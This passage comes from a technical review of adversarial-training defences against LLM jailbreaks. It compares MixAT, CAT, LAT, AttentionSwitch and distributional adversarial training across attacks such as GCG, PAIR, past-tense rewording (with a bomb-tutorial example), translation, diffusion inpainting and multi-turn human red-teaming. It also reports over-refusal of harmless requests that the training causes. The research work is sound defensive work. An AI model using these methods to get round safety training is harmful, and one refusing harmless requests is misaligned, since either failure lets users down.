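| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 92.0 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT was much harder to break than PAP-AT or CAT on every model, and the pattern across attacks was similar from model to model. On Qwen2.5 14B, for example, GCG succeeded on 67.5% of requests against PAP-AT, 5% against CAT and 5% against MixAT, while PAIR succeeded on 50%, 72.5% and 7.5%. The combination in MixAT worked less well on Mistral 7B, where GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests and PAIR on 25%.

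The training also makes the models refuse many harmless requests. All six original models answered at least 94% of XSTest's questions, but two of them answered only about 40% after MixAT. PAP-AT caused much less over-refusal than CAT or MixAT on every model, so the embedding perturbations seem to be the main cause. The Zephyr run that perturbed only paraphrases suggests that the over-refusal may come from perturbing plain requests, which look more like XSTest's short questions. However, XSTest scores are very unstable. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr with different random seeds had the same ALO-ASR but answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests.

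The paper's abstract reports an ALO-ASR below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. Its results on Llama 3 do not fit either half of that claim. MixAT's own figure there is 25%, and the released LAT model scores 40%:

| Measure on Llama 3 8B | Original | Released LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 45.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
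| Human templates | 82.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| At least one attack | 90.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest requests answered | 98.0 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 100) | 73.3 | 67.3 | 55.6 |

Attacks succeeded against MixAT on six fewer requests out of 40 than against the released LAT model. But the released LAT model answered considerably more of XSTest's harmless requests, scored higher on MT-Bench and stopped every GCG attack without training on any attack texts, so a developer might reasonably prefer it. The LAT model that the researchers retrained did much worse.

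LAT perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers during training, but the resulting model still had some trouble with reworded requests. This suggests that perturbing deeper layers reduces CAT's weakness to rewording but doesn't eliminate it. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because LAT and MixAT use different harmful requests, losses and training schedules. The researchers also didn't perturb the hidden layers while training on paraphrases. If deeper perturbations already provide much of the benefit of training on paraphrases, adding paraphrases to LAT would help less than adding them to CAT.

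### How much can 40 requests show?

The researchers used the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set that do not concern copyright. An attack that never succeeds on these 40 requests may still work on others. If its true success rate were $p$, the probability of no successes would be $(1-p)^{40}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 7.2%. The measured attack success rates of zero for MixAT on Zephyr are thus compatible with true rates of up to about 7%.

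A larger test supports this. The researchers ran direct requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN on all 240 of HarmBench's non-copyright test requests. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of them against MixAT, compared with none of the original 40. Against CAT, the figure fell from 70% to 56.2%. MixAT still did much better than CAT, but it had not eliminated these attacks. The test excluded GCG, which would have taken six days of processor time for each model.

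Sampling error also affects the ALO-ASR. For Zephyr, the standard 95% intervals are about 7% to 29% for MixAT, 12% to 38% for DualAT and 52% to 80% for CAT. Chance could easily explain the difference between MixAT and DualAT at their default settings, but not that between MixAT and CAT. Repeating the attacks supports this. Without human templates, three sets of attacks on the same MixAT model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%, while the lowest of the three CAT figures mentioned earlier was 40%.

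The researchers ran their main tests on models compressed to 4-bit precision, which made both methods look more robust than they did at full precision. Versions of Zephyr trained and tested at full precision had an ALO-ASR of 90% with CAT and 22.5% with MixAT. Sampling several answers also helps an attacker. When the researchers drew ten answers to each prompt from the Llama 3 MixAT model, a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random, increased the chance that at least one answer was harmful.

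The choice of attacks can change how the methods rank. Zhang and colleagues tested the released CAT and MixAT models on 40 HarmBench requests, using direct requests, human templates, AutoDAN and GCG. On Llama 3, these attacks succeeded 1.25% of the time on average against CAT and 3.1% against MixAT, so MixAT's advantage disappeared. They did not test persuasive paraphrases, PAIR or TAP, the attacks that paraphrase training mainly helps against.

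Leaving out suffixes and templates has the opposite effect. *MIXAT* tests its Zephyr models on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, using only direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR as attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 50% of the requests against CAT, 15% against PAP-AT and none against MixAT. On this test alone, paraphrases would seem far more valuable than perturbations.

GCG results also differ between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues report that GCG never succeeded against the released MixAT version of Zephyr, but three GCG runs in *MIXAT* succeeded on 12.5% to 17.5% of requests. If the true success rate were 15%, the chance of no successes in 40 attempts would be about 0.2%, so the two groups probably ran the attack differently or tested different versions of the model.

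The advantage against PAIR does hold in another test. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found that PAIR succeeded on 3% of 100 other requests against MixAT with added suffixes, compared with 13% against CAT and 15% against LAT. However, a newer attack succeeded on most requests against all three.

### A defence that needed no attack texts

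The strongest evidence against needing varied texts comes from a method that uses no internal disturbances either. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, leave a model's weights unchanged and adjust how strongly some of its attention heads contribute. A head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block, each of which gathers information from the text in its own way. If $o$ is a head's output at some position, AttentionSwitch replaces it with

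$$\hat o = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the head's normalised query, the vector that determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and $d is the length of that vector. The parameters $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor $\alpha$ lies between 1/5 and 5. The method can therefore weaken or strengthen a head without changing the direction of its output.

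Training also selects which fifth of the heads to adjust. The training data pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the original model's answers, and no adversary searches for failures. The adjustments remain in place when people use the model, but they apply only while it reads the prompt, so they affect the answer through what the model has stored about the prompt.

Obidov and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, using just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. To see whether variety mattered, they changed only the harmful prompts. These are averages over the five models, in per cent:

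| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Ordinary instructions answered | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.21 | 99.08 | 8.64 |
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Plain requests did almost as well as the mixture of all three, with 96.44% of attacks rejected compared with 96.58%. This seems to contradict the MixAT results, in which attack texts made a large difference. It also suggests that a developer might avoid listing jailbreak styles by choosing which parts of the model to train, without using latent perturbations.

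The test attacks make this less surprising. The suite had nine types, with 235 prompts of each. One type was plain harmful requests, which barely count as attacks. Six were automated searches for adversarial tokens, including GCG and AutoPrompt. Only PAIR and the human-written jailbreaks disguised the request in ordinary language. The suite had no persuasive paraphrases, translations or multi-turn conversations. CAT also resists plain requests and suffixes without training on attack texts, so a suite like this would reveal few of its weaknesses.

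The overall averages obscure a difference in the results for PAIR, which succeeded on 6.2% of requests after training on plain requests, 7.7% after training on GCG suffixes and 1.5% after training on human-written jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks rely on role-play and other forms of social engineering, as PAIR's prompts often do. As in the MixAT experiment, training on fluent attack texts protected against another fluent attack.

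More variety didn't always help, though. The DeepSeek model rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but only 72.8% after training on the mixture, even though the mixture included five such jailbreaks. With so few examples, the particular prompts may matter as much as the number of styles. Training on 60 harmful prompts from all three families raised the average rejection rate to 99.05%, but the researchers did not train a model on 60 plain requests for comparison.

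The main test also seems to have reused attacks prepared against the original models. The original models' rejection rates for GCG and PAIR are the same in the main test as in a separate test that attacked each defended model directly. That would be unlikely if the main test had generated new attacks for every defence. Reused attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *MIXAT*, PAIR prompts written against the original Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests when reused against CAT, while prompts written against CAT itself succeeded on 55%.

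In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues let GCG and PAIR adapt to models trained on plain requests alone. AttentionSwitch rejected an average of 85.23% of these attacks, while the other two defences rejected 79.45% and 65.70%. Adaptive PAIR succeeded about 18% of the time, three times as often as PAIR had in the main test. Obidov and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on models trained with the mixture of jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether training on that mixture would have lowered the success rate.

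## Which new jailbreaks still get through, and why?

PAIR needs a second model and repeated attempts to adapt to a defence. Some jailbreaks that get past safety training are much simpler, and anyone could write them by hand.

### Asking about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. A request for a bomb-making tutorial, for example, became a question about how people made bombs in the 2020s. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted it as broken if any of them worked. They then did the same with the future tense. These are some of the attack success rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

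| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, because a single past-tense question already succeeded on 57% of requests against GPT-4o. Future-tense questions were given the same number of attempts but usually succeeded less often, so the models may treat questions about history as safer. R2D2 was an exception, almost as vulnerable to the future tense as to the past. This fits the earlier finding that it had learned to refuse commands but would often answer the same request in another form.

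Attack success rates depend on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the past-tense attack had a 56% success rate against R2D2. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test LAT. The nearest evidence is a single example, a prompt about the history of Molotov cocktails that Sheshadri and colleagues used to jailbreak their own model.

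The past-tense jailbreak is easy to train against. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. The model then refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. A few hundred examples of one style therefore protected the model against new requests in that style, as a list-based defence is meant to do, but someone had to identify the style first.

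### Translation

In 2023, translation looked like an equally serious gap. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that an attacker could get past GPT-4 about as often by trying translations into several languages with little training data as by using more elaborate jailbreaks.

Later evidence is mixed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) includes tests of Mistral 7B in several languages before and after adversarial training. The training cut the attack success rate from 50.7% to 5.8% in Mandarin, from 31.2% to 1.7% in Thai and from 14.5% to 2.1% in Guarani. In Zulu the rate was already 6.6% for the original model, perhaps because it knew too little Zulu to give a useful harmful answer. DeepRefusal also resisted translated requests, but two of the suffixes that got past ReFAT did so after shifting the model into Italian or colloquial English.

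Commercial models have improved too. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated harmful prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and tried them on models from five companies. Single translated prompts were ineffective. Marx and Dunaiski identify translation quality as the critical factor, so poor translation may protect a model as much as its training does.

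Translating a prompt is thus, on its own, a weaker example of a remaining gap than changing its tense. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) points out that most earlier work is in English and doesn't test attacks against defences, so few studies address translation directly.

### What the training requests leave out

Hu and colleagues argue that past-tense and translated prompts both get through because adversarial training protects the neighbourhood of each training request, but the requests cover very little of natural language. A past-tense question, for example, is an ordinary sentence that lies outside all of these neighbourhoods.

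To make this precise, let $q$ be the distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful answers $\hat y$ as they occur together in natural language. The robust loss $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ of a pair is the model's loss under the most damaging permitted disturbance. There are then two averages to consider:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,\hat y;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,\hat y_i;\theta)$$

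The population robust risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ averages over everything people might write that leads to a harmful answer. Training can directly reduce only the empirical robust risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}$, which averages over the $n$ pairs in the training data.

Suppose that 70% of such prompts are commands, 20% are questions about the past and 10% are in another language. After training on commands alone, the average robust loss might be 0.1 for commands, 3 for questions about the past and 2 for the other language. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is $0.07 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.87$. A better search for perturbations around the commands could remove at most 0.07 of that, unless the model also generalised to the other two kinds of prompt.

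Adversarial training can fail if it misses the worst disturbance around a request or if the requests it uses are unrepresentative. According to Hu and colleagues, research has concentrated on finding disturbances and neglected the choice of requests.

Attack prompts can be model-specific or data-specific. A model-specific prompt, such as one with a GCG suffix, is much more likely to occur with a harmful answer under one model than in ordinary text, and it usually fails on other models. A data-specific prompt is one that occurs with harmful answers in ordinary text. It tends to work on many models because they learn from much the same text.

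### Working backwards from the answer

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate new requests to train on. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily answer a given prompt, but it is hard to get a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a fixed answer, it can fill in the blank prompt with many samples that would plausibly lead to that answer, which is known as inpainting.

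Hu and colleagues took harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training set and gave LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, the compliant answer to each. It sampled 1,000 prompts per behaviour. They ran these on the model they wanted to defend, scored its replies with StrongReject and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, or 1,600 in all. Training then applies CAT's embedding disturbances to these prompts:

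$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y,\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution, $y$ is a refusal, and the last term keeps the model close to the original on harmless conversations. The researchers removed CAT's cutoff on the away loss and its bound on the length of the disturbance, so only the number of search steps limited the disturbance. They made the same changes to the CAT model they used for comparison.

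The test used 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Two of the attacks rely on many attempts. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words and altered letters, and the repeated direct request samples 1,000 answers to the original wording. The inpainting attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. Another defence in the comparison, circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal activations change course when it begins to produce harmful content. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

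| Measure | Original | CAT | LAT | MixAT with suffixes | Circuit breakers | Sampled prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Best-of-N | 99 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 56 | 88 | 0 |
| Repeated direct request | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 98 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 92 | 23 | 32 |
| At least one attack | 100 | 88 | 94 | 77 | 94 | 88 | 36 |
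| XSTest requests answered | 66.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Inpainting succeeds on at least three-quarters of the requests against every earlier defence, including 94% against LAT. DAT cuts inpainting's success rate to 32% without losing more general ability than CAT does. The results on Qwen2.5 14B were similar, with at least one attack succeeding on 18% of requests against DAT, 75% against MixAT and 93% against CAT. DAT's search took 40 steps on that model and CAT's took 20, so the comparison between them was not perfectly even.

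An overly tight limit on the length of the disturbances can't explain the gap, because this version of CAT had no such limit and inpainting still succeeded on 88% of requests. However, a search of 20 steps may still have left much of the surrounding space unexplored.

### How much of the gap does DAT close?

DAT's large advantage over CAT and MixAT in the at-least-one rate comes from the inpainting attack. Without it, the results for the individual attacks imply a rate between 13% and 17% for CAT, between 8% and 18% for DAT, and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. DAT might then be no better than CAT and worse than MixAT, but it would still be much better than circuit breakers, which Best-of-N defeats on 56% of requests.

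The inpainting attack also generates its prompts the same way as DAT's training data, which makes it a favourable test for DAT, much as GCG was for R2D2. The test requests came from a different benchmark, so the model did generalise to new requests. But Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with failures on past-tense and translated prompts and do not test it on either, so it is unknown whether DAT fixes those failures.

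The results support the idea that training texts and disturbances protect against different attacks. The model trained on sampled prompts without disturbances resisted inpainting about as well as DAT, but Best-of-N broke it on 88% of requests. Adding disturbances reduced that to zero. In the MixAT experiments, paraphrases and embedding disturbances also protected against different attacks.

When Hu and colleagues increased the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered stayed around 40%. They then compared the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour with the 16 least effective. At equal levels of compliance with harmless requests, the model resisted inpainting on 78% of requests after training on the most effective prompts and 39% after training on the least effective.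 Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, still more than the 16 least effective, so a prompt's effectiveness as an attack evidently matters more than the number of prompts.

It is less clear from this comparison why the effective prompts help. Hu and colleagues think the prompts help because they are data-specific, but they selected them by running them on the model they were about to train, which would also favour prompts that exploit that model's peculiarities. Their transfer test partly addresses this objection, since inpainting prompts aimed at Llama 3 worked on five other models far more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did.

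Their explanation of MixAT's weakness, that its training relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG, is less convincing because most of MixAT's attack texts are persuasive paraphrases in fluent English. A simpler explanation is that 40 persuasion strategies are still a narrow sample of how people write.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to statements about personality traits, with no harmful requests in the training data, and claims robustness comparable to ordinary LAT's with a thousandth as many samples. This result is harder to explain if protection depends only on training near the prompts attackers use. But ordinary LAT defends poorly against inpainting, so a method could match its robustness and still be vulnerable to that attack.

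Training with disturbances does not always improve on training with good texts alone. *SecPO* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model is reading. Its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B let the adversary add ten adjustable token positions to the text, much as a real attacker would add words, and tried putting them in three places. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six versions of this training, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed attack texts. This result is a reason for caution but does not refute the method, because the fixed texts had left little room for improvement and prompt injection is a different problem from refusing harmful requests.

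### What the theorem requires

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk averaged over the diffusion model's prompts instead of real ones, and the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and sampled prompts for a harmful answer, not on the size of a disturbance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

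The proof is sound, but the theorem is only informative if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, because any two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$. If 30% of the real prompts for an answer are in languages the diffusion model never generates, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3. With $M = 10$, the two risks could then differ by 6 without contradicting the theorem, so a model might have a very low loss on sampled prompts and a high one on real prompts.

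Hu and colleagues assume a value of $\varepsilon$ without measuring it. They show that the sampled prompts transfer well and are more varied than those of GCG or Best-of-N, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between prompts. Both findings are encouraging, but varied, transferable prompts can still leave out whole styles. Hu and colleagues also present the improvement from 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour as evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't bear on $\varepsilon$ either. Drawing more samples gives a better picture of what the diffusion model writes without showing how closely that resembles what real people write.

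One could test the sampler by training a classifier to tell real harmful prompts from sampled ones. If it were right 80% of the time on an equal mixture of new examples, the distance between the two distributions would be at least $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$. A classifier that did no better than chance would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the distance was small. The test would also require a representative collection of real harmful prompts, including styles that attackers have only just started using.

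Even if $\varepsilon$ were small, the theorem would not fully apply to the method. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes their distribution, so training no longer minimises the risk in the theorem. The ablation suggests that this filtering is essential. The loss is also unbounded without CAT's cutoff, so it meets the theorem's condition only if clipped.

The most serious limitation is that the population risk is an average over prompts, while an attacker chooses the prompt. If one phrasing in a million always produces a harmful answer, it adds almost nothing to the average, but anyone who learns of it can use it every time. Covering natural language well should make such phrasings harder to find, but it doesn't guarantee that none exist.

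### Harm spread over a conversation

All the training described so far perturbs single requests. A multi-turn attack may contain no single harmful request whose neighbourhood the training could have protected, and the context also includes the model's own earlier answers.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers attack a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat interface. They compared the results with six automated single-turn attacks on the same 240 HarmBench requests. The comparison also covered circuit breakers and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. These are attack success rates in per cent:

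| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 |

The reported success rate of human jailbreaks against LAT is probably too low. A jailbreak counted as a success only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o accepted it, and GPT-4o accepted only 88.7% of those the reviewers had approved. The rate would be about 85% if the reviewers' approval were enough.

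Conversation explains only part of the difference between the columns. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and they could change the model's temperature, while the automated attacks could send only one message. Still, about 92% of the successful attacks across all the defences took more than one turn. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated rates one-to-one.

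The study also didn't have people attack the undefended Llama 3, so it doesn't show how much LAT helped. Several red-teamers found the LAT model harder to break than most, but one thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama 3. A successful attack took 17.3 minutes on average, longer than for any other defence in the study. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found their model fairly difficult to jailbreak by hand. But a delay of 17 minutes is little protection against someone who badly wants one particular answer.

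Some red-teamers noticed that the LAT model would start a harmful answer, stop partway, and then refuse to continue the conversation, sometimes even on harmless subjects. Stopping partway is expected because the loss penalises every token of a harmful answer, including the later ones. The refusals that follow are another form of the over-refusal seen in single-turn tests.

Nobody appears to have published a later multi-turn test of a LAT-trained model, but newer work on other models suggests that multi-turn jailbreaks still get through. Marx and Dunaiski had found single translated prompts ineffective, but they obtained harmful responses in 41.8% to 70.9% of multi-turn conversations in Kiswahili and 52.7% to 83.6% in English. English worked at least as well, so the conversation seems to have mattered more than the language. The models they name in these results, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and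 GPT-4o mini, were no longer new by then.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares its conversations to single machine-written prompts with the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. But the benchmark groups conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which may favour the longer ones.

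It is hard to give a single number for how often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions and found that the measured success rate changed substantially with the judge, because judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn rates because studies also differ in their requests, turn limits and stopping rules.

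In a conversation, an attacker can try to adapt to any defence. Someone who sees how a model responds, or knows how its developers trained it, can look for whatever the training missed, so measuring success rates with a fixed set of attacks usually makes a defence look stronger than it is.

### Larger models and models in use

The largest model in any published test of LAT or CAT appears to be Qwen2.5 32B, from the MixAT experiments, and most tests use much smaller ones. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025), whose method adds a step at inference to reduce false refusals, covers four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also used four models of that size, and their experiments took at least 1,162 GPU-hours. The computation required may be one reason why academic groups rarely test larger models, especially when each attack has to run separately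 against every trained model.

It isn't clear whether larger models would be easier or harder to protect. They may generalise better from the same training requests. MixAT did slightly better on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters than on one with 14 billion, but the difference was only three requests out of 40, and a test of two model sizes on so few requests can't settle the question. Larger models can also understand more languages, encodings and indirect hints, which gives an attacker more ways to phrase a request.

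No developer appears to have reported using LAT in a model it offers to the public. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues released are research versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Companies seldom describe their safety training in full, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none of them use LAT. But it means there is no public record of how LAT performs against large numbers of real users.

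The closest thing to an application is a research system that uses LAT to prevent leaks of confidential information. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) trains an adapter of about 2.1% of the model's parameters for only 60 steps, while a latent disturbance of length up to 2.0 pushes the model toward a leak. All three of its applications use the same settings, even though LAT has needed a lot of tuning elsewhere. However, its developers can specify the leaks they want to prevent, while a public chat model has to refuse harmful requests on topics its developers may not have considered.
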